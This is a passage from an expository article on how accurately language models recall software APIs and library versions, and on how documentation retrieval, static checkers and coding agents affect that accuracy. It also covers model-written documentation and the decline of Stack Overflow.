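Across all ten models, 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks involved at least one vulnerable version when the version numbers were in comments, and 21.8% to 44.3% did when they were in a file. The models' memory accounts for only some of these cases. GPT-5.4 left out nearly every version number in its files, so its 28.1% rate mostly reflects the latest releases, some of which had known vulnerabilities. Writing the numbers from memory added about 18 points to that rate. The study included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, so the rates are higher than they would be for a random selection.

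The same caution applies to the finding that all ten models favor the same vulnerable versions. The most common of these was Django 6.0.1, which is newer than the training data of at least nine of the models, so it must come largely from cases where a model gave no version and the researchers filled in the latest. The version numbers that the models did write are better evidence of a shared preference. For example, 75% of those given for `requests`, a library for web access, were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases.

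These version numbers tend to be old. GPT-5.4's typical choice came out about 16 months before its knowledge cutoff, and the lag for the ten models ranged from 9 to 31 months. The 9-month and 31-month figures are doubtful because the researchers estimated the cutoffs of those two models and four others by asking the models. Even so, the counting argument predicts a lag of more than a year, since a release that has been out for two years appears in far more files than one from last month.

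In the comments, 2,998 of 26,691 library references, or 11%, gave a version that didn't match any published release. The total includes libraries for which the model gave no version number, so the share among the numbers it did write is closer to 14%. A typical error, like an invented function name, almost follows the real convention. For example, the model gave version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, an image-processing package whose releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

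Old library versions can also stop a program from working. In a separate set of programming tasks, the versions that DeepSeek V3.2 wrote in comments installed and passed an automatic type check in 91% of cases with Python 3.10, but in only 34% with Python 3.12. Python 3.12 removed a module called `distutils`, which many older packages need during installation. To confirm that the versions caused the failures, Wang, Wu and colleagues left the code unchanged and tried neighboring releases in tasks that had failed to install. This fixed 17% to 55% of them, depending on the model.

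Telling the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities had almost no effect. The share of affected tasks fell from 46.2% to 44.0% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 50.5% to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the vulnerabilities were public before the models' cutoffs, so the training data could have covered them, but recalling which releases each one affects is much harder than recalling a popular version number. When the prompt listed safer versions, the shares fell to 10.9% for GPT-5.4 and 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

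## Supplying the documentation alongside the question

Listing safer versions in the prompt helped because it supplied a fact that the models lacked. Documentation-augmented generation does the same for any API fact. Comparing a model's answers with and without the documentation page shows how much information the model was missing. The method also introduces new errors, because the search can return the wrong page and the model can fail to use the right one.

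### Draft, search, add the page, try again

Jain and colleagues tested a version with four steps on their CloudAPIBench tasks:

1. The model drafts the call from memory. For the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment", it might write `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which doesn't exist.
2. A program reduces the draft to the words that identify the function and searches an index of AWS and Azure functions. The search uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.
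3. The program puts the documentation it found in front of the original prompt.
4. The model writes the call again.

A wrong draft is still useful as a search query because it often shares words with the right name, such as `upgrade` in this example. Searching with the whole prompt would add words unrelated to the function.

Jain and colleagues controlled how often the search returned the right page so that they could measure the value of the page separately from the quality of the search. They first gave StarCoder2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, the right page every time and varied how much of it they included.

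| Material added to the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
| Function name | 36 | 52.73% |
| Description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Specification (name, required and optional arguments) | 53 | 86.82% |
| Description and specification | 95 | 87.14% |
| Full page | 685 | 88.75% |

Given only the function's name, the model still got nearly half of the calls wrong, so it was mostly missing the arguments. A description of what the function does helped no more than the name. The specification, a list of about 50 tokens, more than doubled the model's score. The full page was 13 times as long and added only 2 more points.

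CloudAPIBench's scoring favors the specification because it checks only whether a call's arguments fit the signature. Whole programs may need more than a list of arguments. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), a paper on querying building models, cites a test by Chen et al. (not the group behind *Accepted but Wrong*) on 1,017 functions from less common Python libraries. Removing the code examples from the documentation cut accuracy from 0.66–0.82 to 0.22–0.39.

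### When the search returns the wrong page

Real searches sometimes return the wrong page, so Jain and colleagues also ran the test supplying the right page only half of the time. The share of StarCoder2-3B's calls to rare functions that were valid still rose from 11.61% to 46.07%. For common functions it fell from 84.39% to 67.32%, because the wrong pages misled the model on calls it would have written correctly from memory.

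The average over all tasks rose from 41.80% to 54.50%, but CloudAPIBench contains more rare functions than common ones. The gain on rare functions was about twice the loss on common ones. Leaving aside functions of medium frequency, always adding a page would therefore raise overall accuracy only if rare functions made up more than a third of a programmer's calls. For common functions, the search had to find the right page more than 80% of the time to match the model's memory. Returning two or more pages instead of one recovered part of the loss.

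GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test, lost the most.

| GPT-4o, valid calls | Common functions | Medium | Rare | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documentation | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 66.40% |
| One page every time, right half of the time | 54.63% | 53.33% | 47.94% | 51.45% |
| One page only when needed | 94.15% | 82.00% | 55.43% | 74.60% |

When GPT-4o received a documentation page with every question, it scored close to 50% on common, medium and rare functions alike. A model that simply used whatever function the page described would get the same scores, since half of the pages were right. GPT-4o apparently followed wrong pages even when it could recall the correct function, so a model that follows instructions well may be more easily misled by bad search results than a weaker one.

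### Searching only when needed

Both remedies that Jain and colleagues tried start by inspecting the model's draft. One, an index lookup, checks whether the drafted function exists and searches for documentation only if it doesn't. With StarCoder2-3B, this restored the score on common functions to 85.37%, but the score on rare functions fell to 35.96%, compared with 46.07% when the program always searched. The score fell because the lookup can't detect calls to a real but wrong function or calls with the wrong arguments. These two types of error made up 47% of GPT-4o's failures on rare functions.

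The other remedy is to search the documentation when the model's confidence in the function's name, measured as the lowest probability among the name's tokens, falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 to 0.8 worked best for StarCoder2-3B.

Jain and colleagues then combined the two checks, searching if the name was missing from the index or the confidence was below 0.8. With GPT-4o (last row of the table), the program searched for only 3.41% of common calls but 50.56% of rare ones, and the overall score rose by 8.2 points. The largest models of the other four families gained between 6.9 and 16.4 points, even though half of the retrieved pages were still wrong.

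Jain and colleagues say the time needed to write each call twice may rule the method out where speed matters. The confidence check also covers only the function's name, so a call whose name the model gives high confidence would pass both checks even if its list of arguments were outdated.

### When the page contradicts memory

Outdated knowledge is the harder case, because the documentation has to override what the model already stores. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes that eight Python libraries made after December 2023. They asked 11 models, all with earlier knowledge cutoffs, to write a short example using each changed function. Some prompts contained only a short note about the change, for example that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. Others added the function's full documentation.

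GPT-5 mini judged whether each example adopted the change, meaning that the example made at least some use of it. The researchers then ran the examples that adopted the change in the new release of the library. With only the note, 74.64% of examples adopted the change, and 42.55% of those ran successfully. With the documentation, 92.87% adopted it, and 66.36% of those ran successfully.

The second figure in each pair leaves out examples that ignored the change, so it overstates how often a programmer would get working code. The rates are lower when calculated over all the examples, using the numbers Ashik and colleagues publish.

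| Kind of change | Changes | Adopted and ran, note only | Note and documentation | Documentation and self-check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function deprecated or removed, replacement named | 45 | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Function modified | 128 | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| New function | 97 | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| All | 270 | 34% | 58% | 67% |

For the last column, the prompt told the model to reason first, then check its finished code against a list and rewrite it if necessary. The list included whether the old function still appeared and whether the code used any unsupported arguments. With this prompt, about 74% of adopting examples ran, up from 66.36%. Ashik and colleagues report the gain as 11.33%, which is relative to the earlier rate. Most of the gain came from the check, since reasoning beforehand added little.

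Only some of the 270 changes contradict what a model remembers. A new function has no older version to remember, so a failure to use it correctly must have another cause, such as confusion with a similar name. GPT-4o mini, for example, ignored the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, called the older `numpy.unique` and used the new name for a variable. The replacement for a deprecated function is often one the model already knows. The conflict is greatest for modified functions, which keep their names and often change in only one argument. Documentation helped least with these, adding 14 points compared with 28 for new functions.

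That difference fits the idea that what a model remembers competes with the documentation it is given, but the scoring also contributes to the difference. An example that called a modified function correctly but left out the changed argument counted as a failure, even if it ran.

Ashik and colleagues needed models with early knowledge cutoffs, so they used CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, GPT-4o mini and small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, which are old by the standards of late 2026. Many of the failures came from weakness at programming. Of the 781 examples that adopted the change but didn't run even with the documentation and self-check, 47.9% failed for reasons unrelated to the change, such as syntax errors. GPT-4o mini, the best of the 11 models, reached about 80% on all the changes under the same conditions. Newer models would presumably do better, but the study can't show how often they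 would still write code the old way. An example that runs may also not do the right thing.

### How the question's wording shifts the balance

Whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt also depends on how someone asks. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated and extended a 2023 experiment with 31 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a false fact, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. The researchers recorded whether the model gave the remembered answer or the one in the prompt.

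With the same false statement in the prompt, Qwen3-14B gave the capital it remembered 0% of the time when the prompt ended with a plain question and 95% of the time when it ended with the start of a sentence, "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The abstract gives 80 points as the largest effect of wording, but the detailed results reach 95. Every newer family of models had swings of more than 65 points.

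Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question made no significant difference when a model answered from memory alone. Wording seems to matter much more when the prompt conflicts with the model's memory, but the two studies also used different kinds of rewording. Calderon and colleagues asked complete questions, whereas the phrase "Of course" in the other study implies that the answer is common knowledge.

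Several other factors also shifted the balance:

- Replacing the one-line statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow the prompt.
- Larger models tended to rely more on memory, though this varied a lot between families.
- Further training after pre-training made the Qwen3 models follow the prompt more on average, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 follow it less.

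A documentation page resembles the fluent passage more than the one-line statement. This may partly explain why the models in Ashik and colleagues' test adopted changes more often with the full documentation than with a short note. The resemblance also suggests that programmers should ask about the function as the page describes it, without hinting at the usage they expect.

The evidence is indirect, though. Most of the prompts were about world capitals, which appear in training data far more often than any argument of a library function, and none were about APIs. The models also received raw text without the formatting that chat programs add, and the statement in the prompt was always false. An engineer wants a model to follow a correct manual page but ignore a wrong one returned by a bad search, and nothing in these prompts indicated whether the statement was reliable.

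### Checking finished code against the documentation

Documentation can also help after the model has finished writing code. A program can compare every name in the code with the official reference, without having to search for the right page or rely on the model to use it.

Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) built such a checker for Android in *Hallucination Inspector*. It reads the specification that comes with Android's development kit and builds a table of every class, constant and method, including inherited ones. It then parses the generated code and looks up each name. For a chain of calls such as `f.g().h()`, it finds the type of `f`, checks that this type has a method `g`, and checks that the type `g` returns has a method `h`. It can therefore also detect a real method called on the wrong object, which a check against a plain list of names would miss.

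The researchers asked two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Codestral 22B, to make 51 updates to old Android calls, giving them the old code and the names of the old and new functions. Even so, Qwen2.5 got 32 of the updates wrong and Codestral got 36 wrong. The mistakes were often in the code around the call. For example, replacing `setAudioStreamType` requires building an object that describes the audio, and one model gave that object the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which doesn't exist.

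| Checker | Code from | Flagged code that really contained an invented name | Code with invented names that the checker flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination Inspector | Qwen2.5 | 100% | 73% |
| Hallucination Inspector | Codestral | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5 | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | Codestral | 50% | 56% |

The lookup raised no false alarms, while half of GPT-5 mini's warnings about Codestral's code were wrong. GPT-5 mini had only the signatures of the old and new functions and had to judge the other names from memory, so it could make the same recall errors as the models it was judging. The comparison covered only one judge and 51 updates.

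Some of the wrong updates contained only real names, and the checker wasn't designed to catch those. It flagged 19 of Qwen2.5's 32 wrong updates and 19 of Codestral's 36, so a clean result is weak evidence that the code is right. It also missed some invented names, mostly because it doesn't compare argument types. Tileria and colleagues suggest sending the code back to the model until the checker finds no invented names.

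Python is harder to check, because its programs usually don't declare the type of each variable. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* tested two standard type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, on code that six models had written for three sets of library tasks. Between 8.1% and 40% of the answers used library features that don't exist, and automatic checks caught between 14% and 85% of these, depending on the model and the tasks. After reading 600 of the failures, the researchers estimated that an ideal checker of this kind could catch at most 77% in one set of tasks and 48.5% in another. Some errors depend on data that exists only when the program runs, and others came from unclear tasks or faulty tests.

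Finding an error also didn't guarantee a good repair. The researchers gave o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the failed code and Pyright's report. On one set of tasks, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Repairs made without the report did slightly better on both measures.

They also used the libraries' built-in documentation to block invalid calls while the model was writing. This cut invented features only slightly in one set of tasks and had mixed effects in the others. On the tasks where checkers could potentially help most, it also lowered Qwen3 8B's share of correct programs from 34.2% to 29.9%, partly because incomplete documentation made the filter reject valid code. Maninger and colleagues had better results with the same technique, using full specifications of web services.

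### Agents that can read the code

By 2026, many programmers rely on coding agents to look up interfaces. In these systems, a model can search files, run commands and edit code until it finishes a task. An agent doesn't need to recall an interface if it can open the file that defines it.

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) measured what documentation adds in both situations. The study used 11 modules from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, each with a real reported problem to fix. In one test, the researchers removed the module's source file, and a Gemini Flash model had to write the whole file again with the problem fixed.

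| Material given to the model | Average share of tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| The problem report | 0.08 |
| The report and an ordinary machine-written description of the file | 0.21 |
| The report and a description from an optimized prompt | 0.71 |

Although SymPy is a well-known public library, the model could reproduce almost none of these modules from memory. The best descriptions came from a prompt that the researchers had improved automatically by testing whether a model could rebuild a file from its description. The final prompt required exact imports, constants, signatures, defaults and the conditions for every exception, which is close to what a good reference manual contains. In a separate test with five required settings, descriptions that included one, three or five of them led to exactly one, three or five correct answers. Making the complete description 17 times as long did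 not improve the result.

The benefit disappeared when the agent could read the source. On 58 tasks from a public benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 when given only the problem report and 29 when also given a short description of the relevant file. On 15 tasks from Django, a web framework, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9 with the report alone, 8 with a short description added and 4 with a full description added. Arman and Molybog think a long description leads the agent to rewrite a file that needed only a small fix.

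They present this as a robust negative result, but the tests could have missed a moderate benefit. To show that their setup could detect a real improvement, they added a kind of context that other researchers had found helpful. The model solved 15 of 29 tasks with it and 14 without it, a gain too small to show that the setup could detect one. The drop from 33 to 29 wasn't statistically significant either.

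Documentation did help where the code didn't contain the answer. In one hand-made example, an access-control program applied its rules in the order it received them, but its designers intended a priority order that only the description stated. A small model that had to add a function following the intended order failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded every time with it. Library code has similar gaps. An agent can read the default of `exist_ok` in the programmer's installed version of Python's `os` module, but it can't learn from the code of `os.listdir` that the maintainers don't promise any particular order for the results.

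Other tests covered the guidance files that many projects now keep for agents, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. These describe a project's layout, tools and conventions, so they are closer to a handbook than to an API reference. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from less popular ones. Model-written files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% and 2% in the two sets, and developer-written files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%.

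The agents did follow the files. They used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the files may add little for Python because the models already know its tools, and that results could differ for less common languages. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable change in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, and ruled out effects larger than 10 to 15 points. The agents in that study failed at designing features and connecting code correctly, which no guidance file would have fixed.

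Documentation matters more for answering questions about code than for fixing code. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) tested models on questions about well-known Python libraries. They scored between 0.56 and 0.68 from memory alone. Reading the code added 0.231 on average, and the documentation added a further 0.071, a small gain but consistent across models. This fits the `os.listdir` example, because a question can be about a promise or a reason that the code doesn't record.

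Coding agents seldom open an API reference on their own, at least among the files in a project. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents read, searched or edited documentation 3,033 times, and only 40 of those actions (1.3%) involved an API reference. Guidance files and the agents' own notes accounted for 60.5%. After an error, the agents read documentation first in 5.4% of cases and code first in 31%. Gao and Chen found no case of an agent explicitly checking its code against the documentation. The records don't cover websites or source file comments, where much API documentation is, so the agents may have consulted references more often than Gao and Chen counted.

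## Models used in place of documentation

A programmer who asks a model instead of opening a manual sees one answer at a time. Some researchers have had a model write a reference work, which lets anyone check what the model recalls line by line.

### A database written by one model

LAMA tested language models against triples from Wikidata, whereas *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a model to generate the triples. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, listed facts about a subject, then about the things those facts mentioned, and so on. This produced 100 million triples and cost $14,000. People can browse them by following links or query them in SPARQL, a standard language for databases of triples.

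Someone could measure a model's coverage of a software interface directly by having it list every function in Python's `os` module, with arguments and defaults, and comparing the list with the manual.

*GPTKB Studio* (2026) presents a tool for building a database of facts from any language model on any topic. It warns that the extracted facts are only a lower bound on what the model holds, because the wording of the prompts affects what comes out. A fact's absence from GPTKB therefore means much less than its absence from a manual's index, since the model may hold the fact even though no prompt drew it out.

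Another difficulty is that different things can share a name. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a version that keeps such things apart and lets users see how it separates them. In a software database, this would mean separate entries for `java.util.Date` and `java.sql.Date`.

GPTKB Studio is meant to let people inspect everything a model would state, including what is false. It doesn't guarantee that the triples are correct, so they have to be checked against outside evidence. Checking them would take far longer than generating them. A person who verified one triple a minute would need about 800 working years for 100 million of them. Checking a random sample of 1,000 would give the overall error rate to within about 3 percentage points, but it wouldn't show whether a particular triple is right.

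### Reference pages written from memory

In *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write documentation for 48 APIs from memory. They compared it with documentation from their own system, AutoDoc, which draws on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The APIs, 12 each from Java, Android, Kotlin (a programming language) and TensorFlow (a machine learning library), ranged from very popular to rarely used.

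Each page had to cover seven kinds of knowledge, including what the API does, typical ways to use it, its performance and its alternatives. The pages resemble a guide more than a reference entry, because none of the seven is a list of arguments and defaults.

AutoDoc works in four steps:

1. A search model finds ten Stack Overflow answers for each kind of knowledge about the API.
2. GPT-4o extracts the relevant statements from each answer, or replies that there are none.
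3. GPT-4o checks whether each statement really follows from the answer it came from, and the system discards those that don't.
4. GPT-4o merges the remaining statements into one page and removes repeats.

Kou and Zhou split the pages into single statements and graded each one against official documentation, forum posts and tutorials. They counted a statement as wrong if it was only partly correct, or if it gave advice that fails in some versions of a library without mentioning those versions.

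| | Statements per page | Correct | Wrong statements per page | Correct statements also in the official documentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 32.0 | 90.4% | 3.1 | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o, with examples in the prompt | 32.8 | 92.4% | 2.5 | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 33.8 | 93.2% | 2.3 | 82.0% |
| AutoDoc | 21.0 | 96.2% | 0.8 | 65.6% |

Kou and colleagues write in their abstract that AutoDoc's pages are up to 77.7% more accurate than the alternatives. That figure is relative to an older program that uses simple rules to pick sentences from forum posts and got only 18.5% right. AutoDoc was 3 to 6 points more accurate than GPT-4o working from memory.

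They were surprised by GPT-4o's accuracy and infer that it memorized much of the documentation and many of the posts during pre-training. That is probably right for these libraries. But 90% is far above GPT-4o's 39% on the rare cloud functions in CloudAPIBench. A likely reason is that a model writing a page can fill it with facts it recalls reliably, such as that Kotlin's `ByteArray` is an array of bytes, while a question about a particular default requires that one fact. The 90% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model will answer a specific question correctly.

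The last column of the table gives the share of generated statements that also appear in the manual. It does not measure coverage, since a page of ten sentences copied from the manual would score 100% however much it left out. A separate comparison of ten APIs is better evidence of coverage. Between 68% and 83% of GPT-4o's correct statements did not appear on AutoDoc's page for the same API. The two pages were mostly accurate but had little in common, so neither can have been close to complete.

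Kou and colleagues present AutoDoc's low overlap with the official documentation as a strength, because a third of its correct statements are not found there. AutoDoc's lead is small in absolute terms, with about seven such statements per page against four to six for GPT-4o. The main difference is that GPT-4o repeated more of the documentation.

AutoDoc, which uses GPT-4o to write API documentation from Stack Overflow posts, was 99.1% correct on the most popular APIs and 91.1% on the least popular. Stack Overflow has few posts about rare APIs, and when the search found nothing for a section, GPT-4o wrote it from memory. One page lists a `delete()` method for Java's `LinkedList` that removes the last element, but no such method exists. Leaving the section blank would have been more useful. Of AutoDoc's 38 wrong statements, 19 were inventions like this one, 14 were misreadings of a correct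 post, and 5 repeated a mistake from a post. The accuracy of pages written entirely from memory probably drops at least as much for rare APIs, since AutoDoc's drop came largely from the parts that GPT-4o wrote from memory.

### Whether readers notice the errors

Kou and colleagues also asked 12 people to compare AutoDoc's pages with two kinds of page from the competing methods, on points such as helpfulness and conciseness. According to the abstract, all of the participants preferred AutoDoc's pages, but the figure is 80% in the introduction, which isn't a whole number of people out of 12. The participants compared the pages only with other generated pages, not with the official manual, and their preference doesn't show that they noticed the errors. A page with three wrong statements among 32 is accurate enough to earn a reader's trust, and the people who most need the page are the least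 likely to know that `LinkedList` has no `delete()`.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) checked ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions and looked at how often readers missed the mistakes. The study's error rates are out of date because the ChatGPT of 2023 was far weaker than current models, but it is still worth measuring how often models make mistakes separately from how often readers miss them. If valid but wrong calls make up a growing share of newer models' errors, readers could be missing a larger share of the errors even as the total falls.

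Surveys capture only the errors that people noticed. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 66% complained of AI answers that were almost right, and 45.2% said that debugging AI-written code took more time. A developer who followed outdated advice about `mode` in `os.makedirs` without noticing would not have reported the error.

### What programmers report about use and trust

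Stack Overflow's annual developer survey had 30,903 respondents in 2026. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 83% look for answers by searching online and 70% by asking an AI. These categories overlap because search engines now often put a model-written summary above the links. When asked about sources for specific answers, 72% named the people they work with, 63% the code and 60% documentation.

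In a smaller survey from February 2026, which Stack Overflow designed with OpenAI, almost 900 people answered questions about how they combine these sources when they learn something. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that only 1% used AI alone, while 58% used it with technical documentation. Experienced developers started with documentation about as often as with AI (30% and 29%). Early-career and mid-career developers were more likely to start with AI (36% and 39%).

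These answers suggest that models have mostly replaced documentation as the first place to look, and much less often as the only one. They don't show how carefully people check, because someone who reads the documentation once a month and someone who looks up every function argument could both say they use AI and documentation.

In the main survey, Stack Overflow (2026) also asked how far people trust what AI tools produce as part of their work.

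| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" and describes the total, 87%, as a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is doubtful because the answers on offer changed. A person who trusts only what they can verify now counts as trusting, but might well have counted as distrustful in 2025. The earlier surveys at least resemble each other more closely. In those, trust in the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers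 rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025). (Stack Overflow's own 31% for 2025 doesn't quite match this either.)

The most common answer, to trust a model when its output is easy to verify, is sensible, but it suits some API facts much better than others. A programmer can verify an import line by running it, but usually has to read the manual to check a claim about an unusual input or a different version.

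It is also unclear how well the respondents represent developers in general. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that they chose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. People who have stopped visiting the site because a model answers their questions are less likely to see the survey, so it probably understates how far models have replaced other sources. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the results, because it licenses its archive to AI companies and sells a service that gives companies' AI tools verified information. Findings such as the 93% of respondents who want AI answers to cite their sources help to sell both. This may influence which results the company emphasizes, but it isn't a reason to dismiss them.

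Even a survey with a perfect sample would measure opinions rather than error rates. In 2025, 49% of daily users trusted AI tools, compared with 30% of weekly users. Frequent users may have learned that the answers are good, or people who trust the tools may use them more.

### Fewer questions and fewer visitors

Counting people's actions avoids some of these problems. A public database provides the number of new questions on Stack Overflow, and KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) lists these months among others.

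| Month | New questions |
| --- | --- |
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Language models can't explain the whole decline in new Stack Overflow questions, because the number had already fallen by 47% before ChatGPT existed. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), a Chinese article, blames strict moderation for the earlier fall, since nearly half of new users had their questions closed or downvoted. But that fall took more than eight years, and the number then dropped by 99% from that level in less than four, a fall for which it is hard to think of a large enough cause other than language models.

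The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true decline is probably a little steeper. The count also doesn't measure how many people read the site. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) points out that the site still has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and that it could lose nearly all new contributions while keeping many of its readers.

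Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community made a similar case in October 2026, in a statement that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces. The company argues that the knowledge hasn't disappeared and that people now reach it differently, since its archive helps train the models they ask. In the 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visit the site less for simple questions, and 16% said they visit more to check the source of an AI answer.

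The decline shows that people find the models' answers good enough to stop asking elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether the answers are right. A programmer who gets a wrong answer and doesn't notice won't post a question, and neither will one who gets a correct answer.

Documentation sites have lost visitors too, though few publish figures. The clearest first-hand account comes from Tailwind Labs, which makes Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. The company laid off three of its four engineers on 6 January 2026. Its chief executive, Adam Wathan, explained the decision the next day in a public discussion quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026): "Traffic to our docs is down about 40% from early 2023." Tailwind became more popular than ever over the same period, so visits per user must have fallen by more than 40%.

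Wathan blames AI for the damage to the business. Revenue had fallen by close to 80%, and he says the documentation is the only way people find out about the company's paid products. Revenue fell by twice as much as traffic, so lost visits may not be the only cause. People who have a model write their designs may also need the paid products less. Wathan should know his own figures, but this is only one company, and it depends unusually heavily on its documentation.

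The same month, a member of the Django community worried in *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??* that a similar decline would weaken the project's pitch to sponsors. Django is a free web framework that relies partly on sponsorship. According to the post, the project has no direct analytics on its website, so it cannot directly measure whether traffic has fallen. Other free projects may have the same problem.

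### What later models will learn from

If fewer people write about software, later models will have less to learn from. According to Huxiu's article, the developer Pieter Levels asked in August 2026 what the next generation of models would train on. The article suggests that new knowledge may move into official documentation or the private logs of AI companies. A programmer who works out a fix with a chatbot leaves no record that others can read or correct.

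AutoDoc gives some idea of what could be lost, since a third of the correct statements on its pages were not in the official documentation. Those statements came mostly from people who had run into a problem and explained it to a stranger. Forum posts probably also help models recall facts that are in the manual, because the posts restate those facts in other words and often start from the task instead of the function's name.

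The loss of answers may be more serious than the loss of questions. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Stack Overflow's archive already has answers to simple questions, but explaining how a new release behaves in unusual conditions takes someone with experience of it.

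The main reply to this worry is that people now write documentation for models as well as for humans. Many sites publish a file called `llms.txt`, a short plain-text guide that a model can read in place of the ordinary pages. In *Automatically generated llms.txt*, a thread on the forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, one participant writes that models know Discourse very well as it was two years ago, but that even GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't know about its MCP server, a newer feature that connects it to AI tools. The participant also advises keeping the file short, as "an optional map, not a manifest", because long pages use up the text a model can take in at once. Similarly, in the CloudAPIBench results, a short specification helped nearly as much as a full page.

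A model can read a page when it needs it, so documented facts don't have to appear in the training data. Developers can also generate varied training text, as Lin and colleagues did by training a model on its own study notes. Neither method helps with facts that nobody has written down. Agents can discover undocumented behavior by running code, and Stack Overflow has launched a test version of an exchange where coding agents share solutions. Such an exchange could replace some of what people used to post, if the agents check their solutions well enough.

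The economic part of the reply is weaker. PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue* (2026) reports that Wathan gave his account of the layoffs while turning down a volunteer's proposal to add an `llms.txt` version of Tailwind's documentation. Models don't buy anything, so a company that funds its documentation through visits has a reason to make it harder for models to use. Projects that sell the software itself, or have other income, have a reason to make it easier. Tailwind's case suggests that the greater danger to later models may be manuals that nobody is paid to maintain, since models can supplement a good manual more easily than they can replace one.

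So far the loss of new writing hasn't visibly reduced what models know. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience roughly doubled in the year when new questions on Stack Overflow almost stopped. But most of what models are asked about is old enough for the archive to cover, so a shortage would show up first in recent releases. The decline that Cipollone and colleagues found on functions changed in newer releases would fit a shortage, but it could also appear if people were writing as much as ever, because text about a release takes time to accumulate. Comparing how much public text releases from 2018 and 2024 each attracted in their first two years would help separate the two explanations.
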